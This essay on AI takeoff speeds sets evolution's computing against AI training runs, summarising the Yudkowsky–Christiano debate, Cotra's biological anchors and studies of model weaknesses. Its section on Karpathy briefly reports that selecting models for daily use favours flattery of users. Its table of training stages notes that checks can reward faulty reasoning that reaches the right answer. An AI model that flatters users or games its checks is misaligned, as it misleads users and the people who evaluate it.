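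He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, a single neutron produces a total of 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000, before the reaction dies out. In a reactor with almost the same design, the figure could be 1.001, and the reaction would grow by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations.

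Yudkowsky reads the fossil record more cautiously than people who shorten the argument to the claim that a tripling of brain size made all the difference. On his reading, brains grew because extra brain tissue began to add more to fitness, presumably because its wiring improved, so the growth does not directly show how much intelligence a larger brain provides. In *New report*, a 2013 outline of his longer paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he also leaves open how much of our lead over chimpanzees comes from individual cleverness and how much from a one-time gain when people began to accumulate knowledge. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross a critical threshold, or that crossing one might take an entirely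 different architecture.

The premise that the change was small is open to doubt. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and nobody knows how many of these differences affect the brain. Selection also acted over roughly a quarter of a million generations. The change could therefore have been substantial, even if it looks small compared with the whole history of life.

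### Christiano's reply

Christiano argues that selection did not act mainly on chimpanzees' ability to develop technology, do science or accumulate culture, so chimpanzees don't show how good a mind of their kind could be at these things. These abilities overlap only a little with what helps a chimpanzee reproduce. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at all three but never spread. When such skills later began to help our ancestors reproduce, selection could quickly favour one of these improvements after another. Christiano adds that people who pass on knowledge help the group far more than themselves, so selection on individuals only weakly favoured passing it on, even when doing so would have helped the species take over the world.

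More generally, a quantity can change abruptly if nobody is trying to improve it. Mobile phones, for example, became good torches rather suddenly when manufacturers added a bright light for taking photographs. Their cameras had been improving for years, but most phones had been nearly useless as torches. A company that wanted to sell torches would have put a bulb in its first model and improved it a little every year.

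Christiano thinks AI developers are like the torch company because they want useful systems from the start. If general reasoning is very useful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get some of it early. Someone will also build and sell a mediocre version before anyone can build an excellent one. So an AI system one step short of human ability will already include the simple improvements that chimpanzees lack, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

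Christiano's reply limits how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose that intelligence, when selected for, either jumps or rises smoothly. If it rises smoothly, let $q$ be the chance that evolution would still have produced a jump by not selecting for the relevant skills until late. If it jumps when selected for, the chance that evolution would have produced a jump is at most 1, so the human case can multiply the odds of jumpy intelligence by at most $1/q$. A person who starts with even odds and thinks $q$ is one half should end up no higher than 67 per cent. If $q$ is one tenth, the limit is 91 per cent. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

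A reader asked Christiano whether the reply also works for the gap between an average person and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size. Christiano thought it did, but less well, because selection came closer to favouring technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim for generality, but not that it would therefore be smooth. He thought Christiano had shown only that the human case might not apply, and had then relied on an intuition that things usually go smoothly. Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It added few new ideas to earlier AI systems, yet it broke the trend in Go performance, which its developers were trying to improve. That is a counterexample to any rule that an optimised quantity always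 rises smoothly, although DeepMind also put far more money and computing power into Go than earlier programmers had.

### Why other animals lack culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo tested Christiano's account on one ability, the accumulation of culture. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good social skills and general cognitive skills, such as memory, but lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. No other animal seems to have even a simple language, though parrots can pronounce words. Ngo considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

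| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It would not help them much without better general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could jump even if developers always select for it |
| Selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Developers who select for it can avoid the jump |
| It is too complex for them to acquire without those skills | 15% | AI systems could gain some skills quickly once they have the prerequisites |

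Ngo supports the first explanation with a model of copying. Suppose that somebody invents a technique and teaches it to one person, who teaches it to another, and so on, and that each learner copies it correctly with probability $p$. The chain reaches a second person with probability $p$, a third with probability $p^2$, and so on. Counting the inventor, the expected number of people in the chain is

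$$1 + p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

| Chance of copying correctly | Expected length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising the accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the expected length of the chain from 10 people to 20. If selection improves accuracy by one percentage point every thousand years, going from 0.50 to 0.90 takes 40,000 years and adds eight people to the chain. The next 5,000 years add ten more, and the 4,000 years after that add eighty. Techniques suddenly begin to last long enough for later generations to improve them, even though selection never speeds up.

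The reactor formula applies here too. If everyone who knows the technique teaches two people instead of one, $2p$ replaces $p$, and the technique can spread indefinitely once people copy it correctly more than half the time. Larger groups could therefore have brought our ancestors to the threshold even if they copied no more accurately.

This example supports Christiano's argument in one way. When accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the chain doubles in length, but an individual learner becomes only about 6 per cent more likely to acquire the technique, and selection on individuals largely does not act on chain length. However, a breeder who selected directly for long chains would face the same steep curve, so choosing a better criterion would not remove the jump. If techniques differed in difficulty, the number in circulation would rise more gradually, because people might learn to copy fishing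 reliably long before they could copy house-building. Ngo agreed that the model was not conclusive.

The explanation that supports Christiano's view is that selection did not act directly on culture. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. Ngo points out that altruism faces similar obstacles and still evolved in many animals, probably by starting among relatives. He nevertheless finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection, only one or two hundred generations, could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. Fruit flies became noticeably better learners in about fifteen generations, but nobody has tried anything comparable with culture.

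### Can developers miss something too?

Christiano's argument also requires developers to keep finding the simple changes that would make AI much more useful. Ngo gave this a 30 per cent chance, and gave a 50 per cent chance to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture. One reader noted that if the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 per cent. Ngo replied that he had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because an objection to a reply to one argument could not change his overall view much.

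Researchers have overlooked good ideas. Many gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised simple ones in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help a chimpanzee.

A late discovery may matter more if computing power has grown in the meantime. If a new training method triples what developers can achieve with the same computing power, it adds 20 points when their systems score 10, but 200 when their systems score 100. If new methods merely replaced some of the computing, they would not have this effect, and steady growth in computing would smooth over the gaps between discoveries. Ngo tentatively thinks that AI has moved towards methods that multiply the effect of computing, as researchers rely less on knowledge of particular subjects and more on methods that exploit large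 computers. He adds that developers understand little of how their networks work, which makes it easier to miss something major, and that they may be unable to specify the abilities they want.

However, Ngo notes that people can make up for what an AI system lacks. A program that drafts contracts well but cannot talk to clients is still useful to a lawyer, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. This should make AI's economic usefulness rise more smoothly than its underlying abilities.

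Shah defended Christiano by separating what people select for from how well they select. Even if developers searched as clumsily as evolution, he would expect fairly continuous progress so long as they judged each system by its usefulness. Ngo thought clumsy searching made jumps more likely. Shah thought the opposite, because deep insights can cause jumps, as they did with nuclear weapons. Ngo answered that people who are slow to notice a breakthrough let its potential build up until somebody uses it.

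Shah and Ngo disagreed most clearly about an imaginary experiment in which someone breeds monkeys by always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more continuously than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting equally abrupt progress. Shah's answer is more plausible for the long period in which selection neglected culture altogether, but Ngo's copying model gives a reason to expect a steep rise near the end in either case.

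### Did culture remove a bottleneck?

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope explains humans' sudden progress in a way that would make it irrelevant to AI. He argues that animals learn a great deal during their lives and lose nearly all of it when they die, while genes change only slightly in each generation. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

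These figures assume that one adjustment in a brain is worth one generation of natural selection. That is a guess, but Pope's argument requires only that the ratio be very large. On this account, brains improved gradually, and the jump came when culture let our ancestors keep what they had always been able to learn. Evidence from apes partly supports this. Bonobos and an orangutan that people had raised or trained made sharp stone flakes after a demonstration, unlike the untrained chimpanzees. The timing also fits, since human brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone farmed or wrote.

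Pope argues that AI training has no comparable store of wasted learning. Developers train most large models from scratch, but each new one uses far more computing than the last. If every model uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only a third as much as the newest (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Reusing all of that work would therefore add at most a third, far less than a factor of 100,000. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, by routes that evolution did not take. AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own training data faster than human scientists do.

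In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit objects that animals do not lose everything they learn. Parents teach their young, young animals imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. About a tenth of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Kulveit finds it suspicious that evolution would have left such a large gain unused if so much machinery for imitation already existed. The neurons are weaker evidence than they look, because monkeys that have them imitate rather little.

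Kulveit's warning about causes is harder to answer. Chihuahuas are more loyal and less dangerous than wolves, but nobody thinks these qualities caused the ancestors of chihuahuas to split from wolves. Likewise, people now pass on far more knowledge than chimpanzees do, but that may be a result of whatever set our ancestors apart. Fire, cooperation or symbolic language might have come first and made it worthwhile to learn more from others. Kulveit imagines a 128-bit spell that greatly increases the fitness of anyone who can repeat it exactly. Our ancestors might have been capable of passing on such a spell a million years before anybody discovered it.

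The human transition happened only once, and several changes came together, so we cannot tell which was decisive. This counts equally against Pope's confidence that AI lacks the same cause and anyone's confidence that AI has it. Kulveit also doubts that AI training wastes as little as Pope thinks. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new conversation, the idea would not carry over.

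### The record to late 2026

Measured AI progress has been smooth for long stretches, with some sharp changes of pace. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The length of the tasks that the best models could complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks took people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI could also predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used no more than a thousandth as much computing.

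Progress has since sped up. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and in late 2025 it found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR examined OpenAI's records of how badly its models predict unseen text. This error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The records show faster improvement rather than a sudden jump, but fast enough improvement would give people just as little time to react.

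At least part of the acceleration comes from one of the routes Pope described. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But when Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen, the models' methods achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its benefit.

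Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it a chance of 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025, which counts modestly in Yudkowsky's favour. But progress can be faster than expected without being sudden. The run of famous theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 is similarly ambiguous. A theorem is either proved or not, so a steady rise in skill can produce a burst of proofs when it reaches the level that many open problems require.

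Smooth progress so far is consistent with both forecasts. Christiano expects it because developers optimise for usefulness throughout. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until AI crosses a threshold, and the world economy has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one. The indexes also don't measure usefulness directly. Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that two models that roughly tie on its index were 17 points apart when its staff graded them on Epoch's own work.

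The record is even less relevant to why our ancestors pulled ahead. Developers train language models on human writing from the start, so the models always have access to culture. Their progress cannot show what would have happened to apes under steady selection for acquiring culture.

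## How much of evolution's search an engineer can skip

The argument's conclusion is that engineers can surpass evolution while trying fewer variants. Even the smaller number could be too many to test, because evolution tried so many. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimates that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. An engineer who skipped 99.99 per cent of that search would still have at least 10^26 creatures to test.

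Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing it would take to repeat the relevant part of evolution. They were examining an argument by Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that because a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, and before long. In one version, engineers would run an artificial evolution on a fast enough computer, without needing any new insight into intelligence.

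### The cost of a rerun

Shulman and Bostrom leave out all evolution before nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. An engineer also does not have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals because testing each variant usually takes the most computation in artificial evolution, and here each test would mean simulating a brain as it develops and learns.

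About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons and many smaller insects have only a few thousand, so assuming 10^5 for every insect is generous. That gives 10^24 neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, because before farming all human brains together contained fewer than 10^18 neurons.

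The remaining input is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) that a computer needs to simulate one neuron for one second. If this number is $c$, then squeezing a billion years of evolution into a one-year run requires a speed of

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34}\,c \ \text{ operations per second}$$

Multiplying each speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives the totals in the last column. A ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed, so its total would be the same.

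| How the computer models neurons | Operations per neuron per second | Speed for a one-year run | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, treated abstractly | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Each neuron divided into many parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

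Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. Their inputs do produce the upper figure, but the lower one should be 10^34. To reach 10^31, the computer would have to simulate each neuron with one operation every 17 minutes.

The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of improvement in computers would not be enough. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as fast every 6.7 years. A century at that pace gives about fifteen tenfold increases, which would almost exactly reach 10^31 but fall well short of 10^34.

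### What an engineer would leave out

An engineer would not need to repeat all of evolution's search, because much of its selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for instance, keep evolving in response to each other without making any animal cleverer. Where greater intelligence did help, its benefits had to outweigh the extra food and slower growth that a larger brain requires. In very dangerous places, animals die too young to gain much from learning. These conditions slow the spread of each improvement in intelligence and delay any later improvement that builds on it.

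Evolution's search method is also wasteful in ways that would remain even if natural selection had favoured only intelligence. The same lethal mutations arise again and again. Mutations often have similar effects, but evolution cannot use the effects of one to predict those of another. An engineer could use such patterns, arrange tests from easy to hard so that small improvements always earn a reward, and change the procedure when progress stalls. A short test may also reveal as much about an animal's competence as simulating its whole life.

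Shulman and Bostrom admit that they cannot give even a rough estimate of how much computation all this would save. They write that the saving "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (factors of ten), which is a wider spread than the whole range in the table. Taking 25 orders off the highest total leaves 3 × 10^26 operations, fewer than the 3 × 10^31 left by taking ten orders off the lowest.

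The breeders' formula helps explain why the saving is hard to estimate. In the earlier example, selecting for an ability directly improved it about eleven times as fast as selecting for fitness, which is only one order of magnitude. But the ratio grows without limit as the genetic correlation between fitness and the ability approaches zero. A better selection criterion could therefore account for a small part of the saving or most of it.

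### Would evolution succeed a second time?

These estimates assume that a rerun would produce intelligence again, and our own existence is poor evidence for that. Intelligent beings would look back and find that evolution had produced them whether intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000. The fact that we evolved therefore does not by itself show that intelligence was likely to evolve. If our evolution took extraordinary luck, an engineer who reran Earth's history once would almost certainly get no intelligent beings, and might have to simulate an enormous number of planets to get any.

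Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they hold that a person's own existence favours theories on which more observers exist, which would make extreme luck very improbable. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that does not depend on settling the dispute. Octopuses learn well and use tools, although their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but it did not have to evolve in others, so these cases are good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal does not take extraordinary luck. They do not show whether such luck was needed to evolve the first neurons, or to get from something like a crow to a person.

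The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence did not depend on hundreds of very improbable steps. Suppose that it required $n$ steps in a fixed order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction $x$ of the habitable period is about $x^n$. Earth may have 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, so people appeared after about 80 per cent of the period. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21 per cent. With twenty steps it is about 1 per cent, and with a hundred it is about one in five billion. On this model, at most one such step is likely to have happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

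### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020) used a similar calculation in an influential forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimated when companies would be able to afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six hypotheses about how much computing this would take, each based on a biological quantity. The largest, the evolution anchor, was the computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and the animals living alongside them.

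Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations a second. About 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, and roughly 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10^41 operations.

Cotra's estimate is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, because both imply about 10^25 operations a second across the animal kingdom. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra based the estimate on worms, while Shulman and Bostrom based theirs mainly on insects and used the neuron model that needs the least computation. Their next most demanding model would give a total a few thousand times as large as Cotra's.

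Cotra treated the anchor as a cautious estimate, giving an 80 per cent chance that training with 2020 methods would take less computing than this, a 10 per cent chance that it would take about this much and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more. Natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Fitness is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a flood kills animals whether or not they are clever.

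Some critics thought 10^41 was too low because it covers brains but not their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected their estimates in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Nuño Sempere's figures for simulating an environment start at 5 × 10^27 operations, negligible beside 10^41, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10^60. The second figure seems implausible as a requirement. Shulman and Bostrom had already argued that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast instincts and sharp eyesight. Ahuja and Schmidt also report Ege Erdil's estimate that the selection effect could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude.

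Cotra's forecast as a whole is now mainly of historical interest. It put transformative AI around the 2050s, a date that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) no longer considers plausible. The main error was about training methods. Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. With growth in computing included, developers' effective resources rose 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600. Engineers found ways to save computing much faster than Cotra expected, though this does not show how much computing evolution used. (Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's own figure is 10^41.)

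### A training run in 2026

For comparison, the highest estimate of computation used for a model in Epoch AI's database, which Our World in Data charted in December 2026, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Many of the newest leading models have no estimate, so some developers may have used more.

| Estimate of evolution's computing | Total operations | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
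|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end as printed | 3 × 10^38 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end recalculated | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 10^14 |

At Cotra's rate of 10^25 operations a second, training GPT-6 Astra took as much computing as about a minute and a half of evolution. The computing used for training has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that pace the largest training run would reach 10^41 operations in another 22 years. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending, which is unlikely to keep multiplying for that long.

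The comparison slightly favors the engineers because evolution's total includes every failure, whereas Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines a model's figure as the computing for its own training, which excludes separate experiments and earlier models. But even if those experiments and models used a thousand times as much computing as the final run, Cotra's estimate for evolution would still be a hundred billion times larger than the engineers' total. Evolution and OpenAI also produced different things. Leading models surpass people at some kinds of mathematics but remain worse at much else.

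### What the models inherit

Language models are hard to compare with evolution mainly because they learn from human writing. Evolution had to produce brains that could invent language, numbers and proof, and people then spent thousands of years developing these inventions. The results are already in a language model's training data, so its developers can use computing to extract them without repeating the evolution and cultural development that produced them.

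The models take in a great deal of this inheritance. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, learned from about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes of 32 years, reading day and night. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, reached a high standard at the video game StarCraft II with about 10^23 operations, which is as many as evolution performs in a hundredth of a second at the rate Cotra estimated. Cotra cites AlphaStar as evidence that engineers can do better than evolution, but it too began by imitating recorded games between people.

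Suppose we counted all the thinking people have ever done as part of the models' training. Cotra puts a human brain at about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over 32 years. Roughly 100 billion people have ever been born, so their brains performed at most something like 10^35 operations. That is a hundred million times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra, but only a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. The models still depend on evolution's larger computation, because without evolved brains nobody would have written the text they were trained on.

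So engineers' choice of a better criterion accounts for only part of the factor of 10^14 saved in search. The rest comes from gradient descent and from starting with the results of a search that had already succeeded, and nobody knows how much each of the three contributes.

Systems that learn without human examples give a cleaner test. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its designers still supplied the rules and the learning method. Go suits this approach because the rules are exact and a program can check who has won. Formal proof suits it for the same reasons, but most of the abilities we value can't be checked this way.

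## AI systems trained on one task and used for another

The sixth step of the argument is that AI developers can select directly for the abilities they want. At first they mostly did not. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in a text, and people then used it to translate, answer questions and write code. Those abilities were by-products of its training, much as arithmetic is a by-product of evolution. Developers have since added training stages that aim more directly at useful work. If the argument is right, language models should have odd gaps in the abilities nobody trained and improve quickly at the ones developers train directly.

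### Three stages of training

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that begins "I wrote a", where the model should give a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". This teaches the model a great deal, because internet text includes examples of so many tasks. A model that can add, for instance, will be better at predicting what follows "17 + 34 =". But if a mistake is common in the text, the objective rewards the model for repeating it.

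People then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. If three of eight attempts succeed, training makes the steps in those three more probable and the steps in the other five less probable. In many versions the model learns nothing if all eight fail, because no attempt did better than the others, just as natural selection has no effect without differences between individuals.

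| Stage | What training increases | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The probability of the word that came next | Whether the text is true |
| Human ratings | The rating that people would probably give | Faults that raters do not notice |
| Tasks with checkable answers | The share of attempts that pass the check | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |

Only the third stage resembles breeding in which the breeder measures the trait she wants, and only if the check covers everything she cares about.

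### Decoding a simple cipher

McCoy and colleagues studied the lasting effects of the first stage of training. They compared language models to people with bad backs, because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs and standing upright strains the lower spine. They reasoned that a model developed to predict text should likewise have weaknesses when people use it for something else. They tested five models, including GPT-4, on eleven tasks.

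One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode a message, you move each letter back by the same number of places, which works equally well for an ordinary sentence and a jumble of words.

GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much more accurately when the message was an ordinary sentence. When each letter had been shifted 13 places, it correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" but only 13 per cent of messages such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" There was a similar gap on other tasks that have a single right answer.

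| Task | GPT-4's accuracy when the answer is likely text | When it is unlikely text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from a rule of probability called Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{message}) \propto P(\text{message}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

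The first factor on the right measures how well the coded letters fit a possible answer, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second makes no difference. If a model reads the letters imperfectly, its answer will also depend on the second factor.

In one message, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose GPT-4's reading of the letters gave odds of 9 to 1 for "chanted", but "changed" was 50 times as likely in such a sentence. The combined odds would then be 50 to 9 for "changed". If GPT-4 had read the letters accurately enough to give odds of 1,000 to 1 for "chanted", the combined odds would have been 20 to 1 for "chanted". These invented numbers illustrate why a model that decodes more accurately should also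 be less biased towards common sentences.

The size of the shift mattered too. In a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which people use online to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these shifts and fewer than 3 per cent with any other. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode than a shift of 13, but it is less than a hundredth as common.

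These results support the fourth step of the argument, that by-products usually have room for easy improvement. A few lines of code can decode any shift perfectly, so we know exactly how far GPT-4 fell short. But Claude 3 did well with some rare shifts, so training to predict text can produce a more general skill.

McCoy and colleagues also did not retrain a model on text with more examples of rare shifts, which would have tested the cause more directly. They point out that any system that learns the statistics of text would probably have similar weaknesses, whether or not it learned by predicting the next word.

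### A model trained to reason

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its model o1 to work through problems step by step. If training affects what a system does well, this should have reduced the weaknesses without necessarily removing them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were smaller but still present. On the cipher, o1 got 92 per cent of the most likely messages right and 47 per cent of the least likely. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than 47 per cent on the most likely messages.

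o1 was also nearly as good at rare versions of some tasks as at common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for first letters. But it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare version, and when the researchers made other tasks harder, it was less accurate on the rare versions. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

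GPT-4 had to answer straight away, while o1 could reason first and so used more computing for each answer. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 therefore reflects more than the difference in training. The gap between o1's scores on likely and unlikely messages is better evidence that training to predict text still influenced it, because both scores come from the same model.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors". This is one experienced user's impression, and he did not repeat the cipher test. A recent model can also decode a cipher by writing and running a short program, which gets the right answer without making the underlying network any better at decoding.

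### Pressures on animals and on language models

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy extended this way of thinking to all three stages. Animals have to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, and natural selection has given them fear, disgust, curiosity, drives for status and reproduction, and a lot of brainpower for dealing with one another. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning then makes them good at guessing what a task rewards.

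Karpathy also describes a commercial pressure. Companies show different versions of a model to large groups of users and keep the one that brings more people back each day. This works more like natural selection than like gradient descent. Karpathy thinks selecting for daily use favours flattery, which few users would list among the abilities they want.

Karpathy also uses the comparison to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails at any of its many tasks may die, so selection favours broad competence. The consequences are less severe for a model that fails at one task, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry", which many models once got wrong.

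This exaggerates how broad animals' abilities are. Selection required our ancestors to be competent only at what they had to do to survive and reproduce, which did not include multiplying four-digit numbers. Human ability is uneven too, but we notice it less because people designed most jobs around what people can do. Karpathy's more useful point is that we should expect models and people to have different strengths and weaknesses. Models should be strongest where developers have plenty of text for them to imitate or tasks that can be scored.

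### Training what can be measured

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo uses the term "capabilities misspecification" for cases where training produces different abilities from the ones developers wanted. Developers may be unable to give good enough feedback, build a suitable environment for practice, or make several AI systems interact in the right way. Ngo thought they might instead train on whatever was easiest to measure and seemed to need high intelligence, and hope that the skills would carry over to other work. He gave GPT-3 as an example.

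Developers who train an AI system on one task and use it for another are relying on a correlated response, like a breeder who selects for one trait to get another. This worked with the fruit flies, whose learning improved fairly generally, but not with Tryon's rats, whose skill was largely confined to one maze. Without testing, it is hard to know how far a skill will carry over.

Christiano answered that such mistakes might affect a single training run but not the whole field, because somebody will notice that a useful ability is missing and train for it. Ngo found this plausible as a description of the past, but he thought the same could be said of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, a problem many researchers expect to get worse as systems become more general.

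The cipher results give Christiano some support, because researchers noticed a weakness and a model trained for reasoning had less of it. But noticing a weakness helps most if developers can also recognise success. Developers can use a program to check whether a model has decoded a message, but even experts may disagree about whether it has chosen a good research question.

### Two results in mathematics

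Mathematics is the best test of direct training, because a problem often has a known answer and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems whose answers a program can check. AI systems have also gone beyond problems that people had already solved.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, but two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that for very large numbers of points, the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model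 disproved this, and OpenAI's *Milestone* page lists the result as overturning a central conjecture in the field.

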